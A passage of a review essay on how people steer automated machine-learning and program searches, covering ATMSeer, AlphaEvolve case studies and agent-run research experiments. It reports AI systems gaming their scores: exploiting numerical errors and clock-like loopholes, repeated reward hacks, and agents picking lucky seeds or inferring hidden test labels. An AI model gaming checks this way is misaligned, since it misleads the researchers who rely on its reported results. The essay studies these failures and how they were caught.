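An expert may also learn from the search itself. Wang and colleagues built ATMSeer to let people inspect and change an AutoML run in progress. The display shows the spread of scores for each learning algorithm, then the spread for the variants of one algorithm, then a plot of each setting against the score. Users can pause the run, switch off algorithms, narrow the range of a setting, and resume.

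In a case study, one expert used ATMSeer on an artificial dataset with 1,000 examples. After 150 models, the best F1 score (a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1) was 0.887. He noticed that the search had tried extra-trees, a method that combines many randomised decision trees, only three times, although its scores were close to the best. He restricted the search to extra-trees, and after 30 more models the best score was 0.906. In the plots, one setting then seemed to work best between 0.7 and 1. His rule of thumb would have put it at about 0.3, but he followed the plots, and the best score rose to 0.922. The researchers also ran the system 20 times without anyone intervening, with 250 models in each run. Six runs passed 0.91 and none passed 0.92.

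The expert's prior belief about that setting was wrong, and entering it into πBO before the run would have drawn the early trials towards the wrong values. He did better by reading the intermediate results and acting on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that he may have gained by cutting the search space more aggressively than the software would, down to one algorithm and 30% of a setting's range. Hvarfner and colleagues warn about such cuts because the search can't recover if they are wrong.

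This case shows that intervention can help, but not how often, since it involved only one dataset and one expert, who had worked closely with the researchers. Even if his changes had made no difference, his run would have had a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. The scores also came from the same 1,000 examples that guided both him and the search, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

ATMSeer also helped experts find faults in the search itself. The system had tried neural networks far more often than extra-trees, although their best scores were similar. One expert traced this to the selection rule, which treated each variant of an algorithm as a separate option, so algorithms with many variants got more trials. The experts also noticed that the system had tried two versions of another algorithm 27 and 26 times, although one was probably better. The rule compared only the five best results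 of each, and those were about equal. Inspecting the winning model could not have revealed either fault, because both concern which candidates the search tried too rarely.

### More trust does not mean better results

Much of the user research on AutoML measures whether people trust a system rather than whether their involvement improves its results. Wang and colleagues also tested ATMSeer with 13 graduate students. The students answered 99 of 104 factual questions about a search correctly, so they could read the display. Eleven were confident in the model they chose, and twelve were willing to use the tool in future. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ATMSeer helped them choose better models.

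*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment in which twenty students reviewed screenshots from a commercial AutoML system that had built four models for deciding loan applications. Every student saw a basic version and a version that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the system constructed new features from the data. With the addition, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and the number of students willing to put one of the models into real use rose from 3 to 16.

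The extra charts and diagrams didn't improve the models. They may have given the students good reasons to stop being overly cautious, or made them overconfident. The experiment can't show which, because it didn't include both good and bad models for the students to tell apart.

The same students ranked 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance measures came first. How the system had divided the data into training and test sets came 24th, although a performance figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the search had access to the test data. How the system had optimised the settings came last. Professional data scientists might rank these differently.

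Trust can also fall while results improve. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) cites an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who interacted with a machine learning model became less confident in its performance, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. Perhaps they had seen more of its mistakes. Asking people how confident they are in a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether their guidance helps.

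Better work doesn't always come with better understanding. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) gave 18 mostly technical beginners a structured guide to planning a machine learning experiment. Their plans improved, but their scores on a quiz about specific method choices did not improve significantly. Everyone worked first without the guide and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement in their plans.

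### How much of the work to automate

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people who do or manage data science in organisations. They describe the options for human guidance using three modes from earlier work by Lee and colleagues. In the user-driven mode, a person specifies the next configuration to try. In cruise control, the person points the system to a set of configurations to explore. In autopilot, the system handles the whole search. ATMSeer is an example of cruise control. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland argue that most AutoML should probably work this way, but that existing products tend to switch between the other two modes.

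The interviews suggest a problem with letting users choose the mode. People with less technical training tended to want more automation, but they are less able to notice when it goes wrong. Several interviewees worried that beginners would make serious mistakes without realising it, and one manager would have limited AutoML to trained data scientists. Only 8 of the 29 interviewees worked in teams that actively used AutoML, so some of these views are expectations rather than experience. But *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Zöller and colleagues that supports the concern. In that study, users with little knowledge of machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood the model an AutoML system proposed.

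Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in *AutonoML*, argue for automating machine learning further. They point out that a data scientist's choices of model, performance measure and test strategy are open to bias, and that expert time is a bottleneck. Automation could make machine learning faster, more consistent and available to more people. They envisage systems that also maintain their models as conditions change, ideally with people only setting up the task and providing expert knowledge. They don't want to exclude people from decisions based on machine learning, and one risk they list is inappropriate use by people who don't understand it.

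Lindauer and colleagues reply that AutoML has too often been a "press-the-button-once" system. In their view, people frequently don't know all their constraints until they see some results. A bank might discover that it can't use the most accurate model because regulators require an explanation for each decision. An expert might also see a model perform surprisingly well and suspect that information from the test data has leaked into its training. Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that involving people takes up experts' limited time, but expect combining human guidance with AutoML to be more efficient overall. They support this with other people's user studies rather than an experiment of their own.

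The two sides agree that people should define the task. They differ mainly on whether people can define it well enough before the search starts. Interrupting the search wastes time and may introduce mistakes if the task was defined well, but an uninterrupted search will efficiently optimise an incomplete goal if it wasn't.

*AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 AutoML users that offer some support for the second possibility. A research manager working on supply chains explained that a company needs to keep a reasonable level of inventory, which AutoML can't take into account unless somebody specifies it. He had to learn this from industry experts and build it into the objective, and he considered this the most valuable part of the work. Once the requirement is in the objective, software can optimise for it without further help.

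Users also invented their own checks. An engineer in finance compared credit scores from AutoML with those from the company's existing model, and treated a large difference as a sign of trouble. This check is easy and requires no understanding of the search, but it would miss errors that both models share and could flag a real improvement as a problem. Other users looked at how the error changed during training, or sampled several of the models that the search had tried.

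### What changes when agents write the code

In the AutoML systems above, people list the algorithms and the permitted range of each setting, and the search stays within those limits. Language-model agents can write the training program. AIDE, which Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues described in 2025, drafts several complete programs, then repeatedly picks one to debug or improve, and keeps the versions in a branching tree. Some agents, such as the one in AgenticEvolve, also decide which experiments to run, whereas Bayesian optimisation uses a formula to choose them.

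Agents can therefore take over work that older AutoML left to people. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees said their team spent 40% to 50% of its time bringing data together, and an agent can write much of the code for that. But experts no longer have a short list of algorithms and ranges to check before the run, and a display like ATMSeer's is harder to build when candidates don't share settings.

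Experts also supply their knowledge differently. In 2024, Lindauer and colleagues suggested language models mainly as an interface through which specialists in other fields could describe their goals and knowledge in ordinary words. An expert can now write that the learning rate should be near 0.001, which is much easier than specifying a probability distribution. But a sentence in a prompt has no β/n term to reduce its influence as the search proceeds. The agent might follow a wrong hint for the whole run or drop a correct one after the first failure, and no theorem limits how much either error can harm the search.

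Agents still face the older problem of choosing a winner by an imperfect score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Edan Toledo and colleagues tested agents on past Kaggle competitions. The agents chose their final entries by score on validation data. They would have won noticeably more medals if, from the programs they had already written, they had submitted the ones that did best on the hidden test data.

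## How do experts steer a search through the problem they set?

An expert who hands a search to a code-writing agent still decides how to state the problem, which program to start from and how to score the attempts. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that searches among programs, is the best-documented case. Its users have found that the system often cannot make progress on a mathematically sound problem, and that much of their influence comes from rewriting the problem.

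### What each part of the specification controls

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks some of its better programs, has a language model change their code, and scores the results. Users steer this loop through the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluation function.

The problem statement goes into the language model's prompt, where it influences which changes the model proposes but not which programs survive. Georgiev and colleagues saw this difference with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. They prompted the model for a method that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those values, but the program whose results they plotted performed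 unevenly on other sizes.

Users can mark which parts of the initial program the search may change. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. They had to let the search change enough code to find improvements, but not so much that it could alter the security guarantees. The evaluator rejected any candidate that failed the correctness tests and scored the rest by their running time on real hardware. Within 24 hours, the time for one core operation fell from 10 milliseconds to 4. A programmer still reviews the best program before merging it into the software library.

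The program a search starts from can be too simple or too strong. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes one task in which the search stalled because its first program was too simple, and another in which a strong first program led to worse results than a simple one because it confined the search to small refinements. The paper recommends starting from three to five different programs.

The user controls the search most firmly through the evaluation function, because AlphaEvolve can't modify it during a run. The user's mistakes also do the most damage there.

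### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues spent nine months designing an interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts. Eleven mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, then used it for three months. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, each could run as many experiments as they liked on problems they chose.

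The researchers interviewed participants after three or four weeks and collected their messages from a chat channel shared with the developers. They also logged the settings, running times and programs of all the experiments. Two researchers separately labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then resolved the differences between their labels.

From this material, Bäuerle and colleagues describe two activities that alternate in the outer loop. "Intentmaking", their term, means discovering, framing and refining what one wants by working with the system. "Sensemaking", an older term, means interpreting and diagnosing the results. Programmers using a coding assistant usually know what they want and have to communicate it. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that in open-ended research, people work out what to ask for partly by seeing what their earlier requests produced. Lindauer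 and colleagues made a similar argument about AutoML, and this study has records of people working this way.

Most participants began with a brief description and let an AI assistant draft all three parts of the specification. One deliberately didn't think for long first, because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guesses. Participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One participant's log for a problem about matrices records a series of short runs with gradual changes to the setup, followed by runs lasting several days.

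Bäuerle and colleagues compare steering a search to laboratory work, in which scientists study nature but also calibrate their instruments. A disappointing score might mean that no better construction exists, or that the specification makes a good one hard to find. Users learned to tell which was the case mostly by trial and error.

Because experiments were easy to draft, participants accumulated dozens of nearly identical ones and struggled to remember how they differed. One reported that the assistant, when asked to update a single function, sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. The rule that AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator therefore protects it only during the run. A language model may have written the evaluator beforehand, and a mathematician who doesn't read Python has to judge it by its behaviour.

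### Asking for a search instead of an answer

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In the plane it is 6, because six coins fit exactly around a seventh of the same size. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the answer, and the best known arrangement before AlphaEvolve had 592 spheres.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and placed each centre at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere touched the central one. The evaluator then only had to measure overlaps. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of spheres i and j, then:

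loss = sum of max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ) over all pairs of spheres

A loss of zero means that the arrangement is valid. Suppose five of six coins are in the right place and the sixth is 6 degrees out of position, so that it overlaps a neighbour. The loss is 0.18. At 3 degrees out, the loss is 0.09, and this drop guides the search towards a valid arrangement. A score of "valid" or "invalid" would be the same for both arrangements. With seven coins, which can't fit, the loss never falls below 1.85.

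In 11 dimensions, an arrangement of 593 spheres is a list of 6,523 coordinates. The in-house experts working with Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better when they framed the problem as a time-limited search that updated the points and the search function together, rather than asking for a program that outputs a good list. In this method, described earlier and called "search mode" by Georgiev and colleagues, each program has a fixed time to improve the best arrangement found so far. Programs that explore broadly may score well early on, while those that make fine adjustments may do so later. AlphaEvolve eventually found an arrangement of 593 spheres.

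This limits what a person can learn by reading the winning program, which may be only the last in a chain of specialised searches, each starting from the points found by the one before. The program may neither explain the result nor reproduce it from scratch. The arrangement of spheres is easier to check, because a computer can measure the distances between all 175,528 pairs in moments. Rounding usually makes the loss tiny instead of exactly zero, but if it is small enough, a mathematical argument can show that an exact solution lies nearby.

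Georgiev and colleagues learned the value of search mode when they failed on the first problem they tried. They had asked AlphaEvolve directly for a mathematical function with certain properties. Calls to the language model were the bottleneck, so they had the evaluator also test thousands of simple variations of each function, which restricted the system by imposing their own search method on it. They had also allowed functions of any shape, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting errors in the numerical integration.

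Georgiev and colleagues say they would now use search mode and allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of equal intervals. This restriction makes this kind of cheating much harder. The integrals in the problem measure how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For a step function, the overlap follows straight lines between a finite number of points as the shift changes, so the evaluator can calculate its minimum exactly. They haven't reported a second attempt at this problem, but the same setup improved the previous bounds on several related problems.

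*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate evolutionary systems with much simpler ones. On mathematical bounds, the search space affected the results far more than the search algorithm did, and simple and complex systems performed similarly when they searched the same space. If that holds generally, a user may gain more from choosing a better representation than from switching to a more sophisticated system.

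### Giving credit for near misses

Another problem from the study shows how people redesign a score. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a discussion between a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team about using as few hyperplanes as possible. They don't name the problem, but the details match one in *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025), which is to find the fewest hyperplanes needed to slice every edge of an n-dimensional cube. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on. It slices an edge if the edge's two ends lie on opposite sides of it.

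Slicing every edge of an n-dimensional cube is easy with n hyperplanes, one across each direction. A cleverer construction needs only 5n/6, rounded up, or 9 in ten dimensions. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (2026) presents 8 hyperplanes that slice all 5,120 edges of the ten-dimensional cube.

Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes, and any set that misses an edge is invalid. A search that has found a valid set of 9 then gets no guidance towards 8, because a set of 8 that misses one edge scores no better than a set that misses 2,000. The team member called this reward too sparse. The participant asked about partial scores and suggested counting the edges sliced, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing 100%. The team member then proposed a high penalty for missed edges.

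A simple version of such a score, with lower values better, is:

loss = number of hyperplanes + λ × number of missed edges

If the penalty λ is too small, the search will favour sets that are nearly complete but mathematically useless. With λ at 0.01, for example, a set of 8 hyperplanes that misses 50 edges (about 1%) has a loss of 8.5 and beats a complete set of 9. Any λ above 1 ensures that a set with the lowest possible loss is complete, because an incomplete set could be repaired by adding at most one hyperplane per missed edge, which would lower its loss.

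A very high λ causes a different problem, because it ranks incomplete sets of 8 far below complete sets of 9. A search that keeps only its best candidate would then discard all the incomplete sets, much as it did under the sparse score. Users can avoid this by fixing the number of hyperplanes at 8 and minimising only the missed edges, as Georgiev and colleagues did with a fixed number of spheres. They can also record the best candidate with no violations separately, as one participant asked, so that nobody mistakes a good penalised score for a solution.

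The developer knew how AlphaEvolve behaves under a sparse score, and the mathematician knew that near misses in this problem can be misleading. Bäuerle and colleagues use the exchange as an illustration and don't say whether the new score led to a better construction.

Georgiev and colleagues report a benefit from graded scores in a problem about infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. They measured how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the touching cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. With seven cylinders, the error fell almost to zero within two hours. With eight, it stopped falling at 0.003, which suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it.

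Their work also supports the participant's warning. Mathematicians have proved that any 17 points in the plane, no three of them in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon. AlphaEvolve found 17 such points that form only one convex hexagon. The score counts the remaining hexagons, so one is as close to zero as it can get, but it doesn't measure whether the last hexagon can be removed.

### How one user's problem changed over eleven runs

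*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), a user's account, shows how many of these decisions a single project can involve. Bäuerle and colleagues cite the project as one of the results of their study. Geometers remove crossings and sharp points from a shape by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling until it can fall no further. For an important class of number systems, nobody knows a ranking function that works in general.

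Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and kept it fixed during each run. AlphaEvolve could change only the function that turned 26 numerical features of a stage into a rank. In the first few runs, it exploited a loophole by using features that acted as a clock, such as the number of certain components created so far. A function can always produce falling values if it can track how many steps have passed. Bérczi restricted what the function could read and had the evaluator check that identical inputs produced identical outputs.

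He also changed the goal. The first evaluator required the rank to fall at every step, which rejected any function that stayed level for a while. The later version required a new lowest value at least once every five steps. This is much easier to satisfy, but it still guarantees that the process ends if the ranks are whole numbers, because the lowest value can't keep falling forever. Someone without his background might have relaxed the rule in a way that let functions pass without guaranteeing that the process ends.

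Bérczi revised the test cases in a similar way. On a broad set of 84 shapes, a typical good function handled only 14. He narrowed the set to 71 related cases, and AlphaEvolve found functions with perfect scores. Another AI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, then found a shape outside the set on which one of these functions failed. Bérczi added that shape and other difficult cases, bringing the set to 100, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve had a function that passed them all. He conjectures that the function also works beyond these cases.

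The project took roughly eleven runs, each lasting between three hours and two days. Bérczi writes that revising the tests, features, penalties and stopping rules took more of his time than anything else.

### What expert hints add

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. Their examples of advice range from a single fact to working code.

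The smallest hint gave no method, but it led to a large improvement on the problem of finding small Nikodym sets. In a plane with finitely many points, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, apart perhaps from the point itself. For a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found a set that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers ran the experiment again and told it only that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. Its results improved immediately and eventually reached that size. If q is 10,201, then q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

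A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6. Mathematicians compare such sets by their size squared divided by n, which here is 16/6, or about 2.67. The lowest known value was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it without advice, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a known family of constructions called Singer difference sets.

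Advice can also be a guess. The largest known set of points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle had 110 points. Earlier researchers suspected that 112 was possible but hadn't found such a set in months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetrical, possibly about axes slightly off centre, with most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 after a few days.

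These cases don't show how much of the improvement came from the hints. The researchers describe few direct comparisons of runs with and without a hint, and in the Nikodym case they already knew the answer they were hinting at. A longer run can also make up for a missing idea. On one problem, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and two other mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. After several more hours, AlphaEvolve found that gradient-based methods worked well, and it eventually reached 0.961.

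Hints also narrow a search. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve tries to get the most out of a hint while keeping its gist, which is a drawback if the hint is wrong.

People can get useful results without specialist knowledge of every problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his team improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two, without expertise in many of the fields.

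### Following a run without reading the programs

Once an experiment was running, the participants in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues read few programs. The programs were long, and some of the mathematicians had little experience with code. They were also mainly interested in the mathematical objects that the programs produced.

On the first day, users checked several times that the experiment was working. After that, they checked about once a day or less. The curve of the best score gave them the most immediate information. It usually rises quickly and then flattens, and users looked at whether recent gains were real improvements or small enough to be chance or rounding error. Some knew what score they needed. One participant would have found a score near −0.5 interesting and could see the curve approaching it, but judged that it would never get there.

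Participants relied most on the curve, followed by the constructions themselves, such as lists of points, and pictures of them. The assistant that sets up an experiment also writes the code that draws these pictures. AI-written summaries of the programs were vague, but they helped people decide which programs to examine more closely. Participants sometimes let a successful run continue to see whether it would find a simpler solution, or whether the result was a lucky configuration or a new strategy that might work elsewhere.

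A picture of a construction lets a mathematician check the result without relying on its score. But if the drawing code misreads a candidate's output in the same way as the evaluator, both the picture and the score will look fine despite the error.

### Testing the specification before the run

A full experiment can take thousands of language-model calls over several days, so a mistake in the specification can waste a lot of time and computation. Bäuerle and colleagues added a quick test stage, in which users run the program and the evaluator in an isolated environment and look at the resulting scores and pictures. Participants used it heavily, treating the assistant's first draft as disposable and correcting it over several tests.

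A second AI system, the critique agent, reads the specification and looks for weaknesses. Its prompt lists patterns that led to reward hacking in the developers' experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues say the agent was effective at identifying common hacks before the search began.

Reward hacks still appeared regularly during the runs. One participant said that often, when they thought an experiment was doing well, it was cheating. The test stage shows how the evaluator scores a program that hasn't been optimised against it, and the critique agent checks for hacks that people have already seen. Neither check can show how the evaluator will score the ten-thousandth candidate, after selection has favoured whatever scores highest. Users partly addressed this with short exploratory runs, which they watched, stopped and restarted with a corrected specification.

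Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many hacks the critique agent caught or missed. They describe many of their aids as simple first versions and acknowledge that they have limited evidence that the aids work.

### How far the evidence goes

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, designed the interface and ran the study, so the researchers had an interest in finding the system and the interface useful. They also took part in the work they were observing. In the hyperplane discussion, a team member identified the problem and proposed the solution. Bérczi thanks Adam Zsolt Wagner, who co-wrote both the study and the paper by Georgiev and colleagues, for guidance on using the system. Mathematicians without such help might have taken longer to find a workable specification, or given up.

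The study had no control group, since no participants worked with a fixed specification, used a different interface or worked on the same problems by conventional methods. The participants' published papers show that experts who revised their problems repeatedly could get new results, but not how much the revisions contributed. The count of 2,300 experiments measures activity and includes many discarded attempts. The quotations show what can happen, but Bäuerle and colleagues rarely say how many of the 11 people had a given experience. To measure the effect of human direction, a study would have to vary how much direction people give while keeping the problem and budget the same.

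The participants were also senior mathematicians, who can recognise an implausible result, and they faced no strict limits on computing, which made it easy to start again. A company paying for each run might revise its specification less often, or spend longer on it beforehand.

Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper by Georgiev and colleagues, told Google DeepMind (2026) that mathematicians can now quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples. A counterexample is valuable regardless of how the search found it, because anyone can verify it. By contrast, a faster program or a new drug candidate may have faults that no quick check reveals.

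Even within mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when a problem had no smooth score to improve. They also think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. An expert can replace a sparse score with a graded one only if they know what partial progress looks like, and nobody knows this for the hardest problems.

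## How specific must human direction be, and when does it help?

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve revised their problems repeatedly, but nobody compared their results with those of people who gave more or less direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In its AutoBenchmark experiment, from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, a research agent receives different amounts of human help as it builds a benchmark for other AI agents.

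### Building a benchmark with more or less help

The agent runs on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. In each of ten rounds, it writes or revises ten tasks, including the files a solver sees, a grading scheme and a reference solution. Two solvers, Muse Spark itself and a weaker Meta model called Muse Glimmer, then attempt every task. The agent aims for low scores on a scale from 0 to 100, because a benchmark that current models already solve can't show where they fall short.

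An agent that only pursued low scores could write impossible tasks, so the agent's own reference solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1 with the real grader before the solvers start. Muse Spark also judges each version of the benchmark on five criteria, such as whether a stronger agent could feasibly solve it. Each round builds on the hardest version so far that passed all five. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score yet, 47.4, but failed on feasibility. The agent went back to the third version and reached 43.5 in round eight.

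With no direction, the agent received only general rules and chose its own subject. At the next level, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should target. At the third level, a detailed brief and curated sources replaced that sentence. At the fourth, a person also gave advice between rounds.

One of the subjects was Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether an AI system can tell if an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism. The scores on the final versions were:

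| Direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed brief and curated sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The detailed brief also made the benchmark harder for two models that weren't used in the search, Nvidia's Nemotron and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The agent therefore couldn't tailor its tasks to their weaknesses.

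Li and colleagues conclude that direction must be concrete to help much, which fits the first three columns better than the last. For Claude Opus 5, the single sentence lowered the score by 14.9 points, and the detailed brief lowered it by a further 17.2. On Graveyard Bench, which tests whether AI systems avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 98.0 to 90.7 with one sentence and to 84.4 with the detailed brief. More than half of the drop therefore came with the sentence.

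### Three instructions partway through

The third subject, SilentTrain Bench, covers repairing faults in training code that make a model worse without causing an error message. The agent had a detailed brief and curated sources from the start, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92.

The researchers then split the run in two. One branch continued without help. In the other, a person told the agent to give solvers a job lasting several hours, to use complete source files instead of excerpts, and to grade repairs by how the code behaves rather than with a fixed checker. The software makes such advice possible by pausing between rounds and preparing a packet with the score on each task, the grading criteria that solvers missed, and links to the full trajectories.

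With the three instructions, Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final version, compared with 88.1 without them. Nemotron scored 48.8 with them and 83.8 without.

The branch without help had the same kind of brief and sources that worked so well on Rebuttal Bench, yet its 88.1 is close to the 90 from the run with no direction. A long brief can evidently leave out the details that matter. The three instructions corrected how the agent was turning the subject into tasks, without changing the subject itself. The need for those corrections would have been hard to foresee before anyone had looked at the agent's attempts. The expert who used ATMSeer to redirect an AutoML run also gained most from what he saw partway through.

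The new grading method complicates the comparison because stricter marking lowers scores even if the tasks are no harder. Marking the same answers with both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the grading.

### How much can ten tasks show?

Each score is an average over ten tasks, with one attempt at each. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9.5 points for each average and about 13.4 for the difference between two averages. Muse Spark's 5.6-point drop between no direction and one sentence could then easily be chance. The 40.9-point drop between one sentence and the detailed brief would be about three times the standard error, so chance variation in task scores is an unlikely explanation.

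This calculation ignores differences between runs, which could be large. The "none" row comes from a single run, which Li and colleagues use as the baseline for both Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench. The agent also picked a different subject in that run, and it might have picked a harder one in a second run. Comparing the sentence with the detailed brief is safer because the subject stays the same.

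Even that comparison changes both the instructions and the sources. The detailed brief came with real peer-review correspondence and annotated datasets, while an agent given one sentence had to find its own material online. One sentence plus the good sources might have worked nearly as well. Running the agent with the sources but no brief, and with the brief but no sources, would separate their effects. Choosing sources is still human direction, but it is a different skill from writing instructions, and a search tool might automate it sooner.

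A harder benchmark also isn't necessarily better. Muse Spark wrote the tasks, graded the answers and judged the quality, so all three steps may share its blind spots. Li and colleagues say Graveyard Bench requires solvers to propose new hypotheses without being told which idea has failed. But their example task names the idea and supplies the clinical trial that refuted it, and the solver has to decide whether the evidence refutes the idea. This tests whether a solver can read a trial report, which is much easier than avoiding dead ends.

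### Fixing the metric and leaving the method open

Two studies involving Anthropic researchers gave agents a different kind of job. People chose the problem and the metric, and the agents looked for methods that scored well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

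PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

People chose the two models, the datasets and the metric, and hid the correct labels from the agents. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences after five days (800 agent-hours), which cost about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23.

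The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The two researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the test server as often as they liked, so reuse of the test data may have contributed to the 0.97. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, or worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time. None of the researchers had foreseen these hacks, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team detected and disqualified such entries.

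In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce one fault at a time. People chose the model to improve and three to five benchmarks for each fault, and they limited each method to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. They also banned copying from stronger models and rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general ability.

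Each method's score was the geometric mean of its progress on the benchmarks, where 0 means no better than the untrained model and 1 means perfect. A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0 on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0. The formula therefore gives the agents a reason to improve on every benchmark without specifying how.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck.

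### Directions, ready-made ideas and workflows

Both studies also tested what happens when people influence the method. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's internals or reweighting the training data. This team improved faster and finished higher than nine agents without assigned directions, which soon converged on a few similar ideas. Even the undirected team reached almost three times the human score.

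More specific guidance made the agents' results worse. Agents given a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, coding and testing did worse than agents given no workflow, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had checked an assumption with a small test. Agents given a large pool of ready-made ideas also did much worse than agents given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed, and the agents wasted computing time on them. These findings come from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale. Claude wrote the ready-made ideas, so their failure is weak evidence about ideas from human experts.

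Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas help by comparing 30 runs that each started from one researcher's proposal with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. They also ran a test on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, using seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents shared one, and seven whose agents each had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first, but this effect disappeared within about 20 methods.

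Assigned directions may have mattered less here because four other agents had surveyed the published literature for the searching agents before each search began. When Chen and colleagues removed this survey in a single test run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Human research therefore shaped the "unguided" runs as well, and Chen and colleagues note that their comparison only tests who should choose the direction. A human idea also adds little if the agents would soon find it anyway. For deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method used the same core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure.

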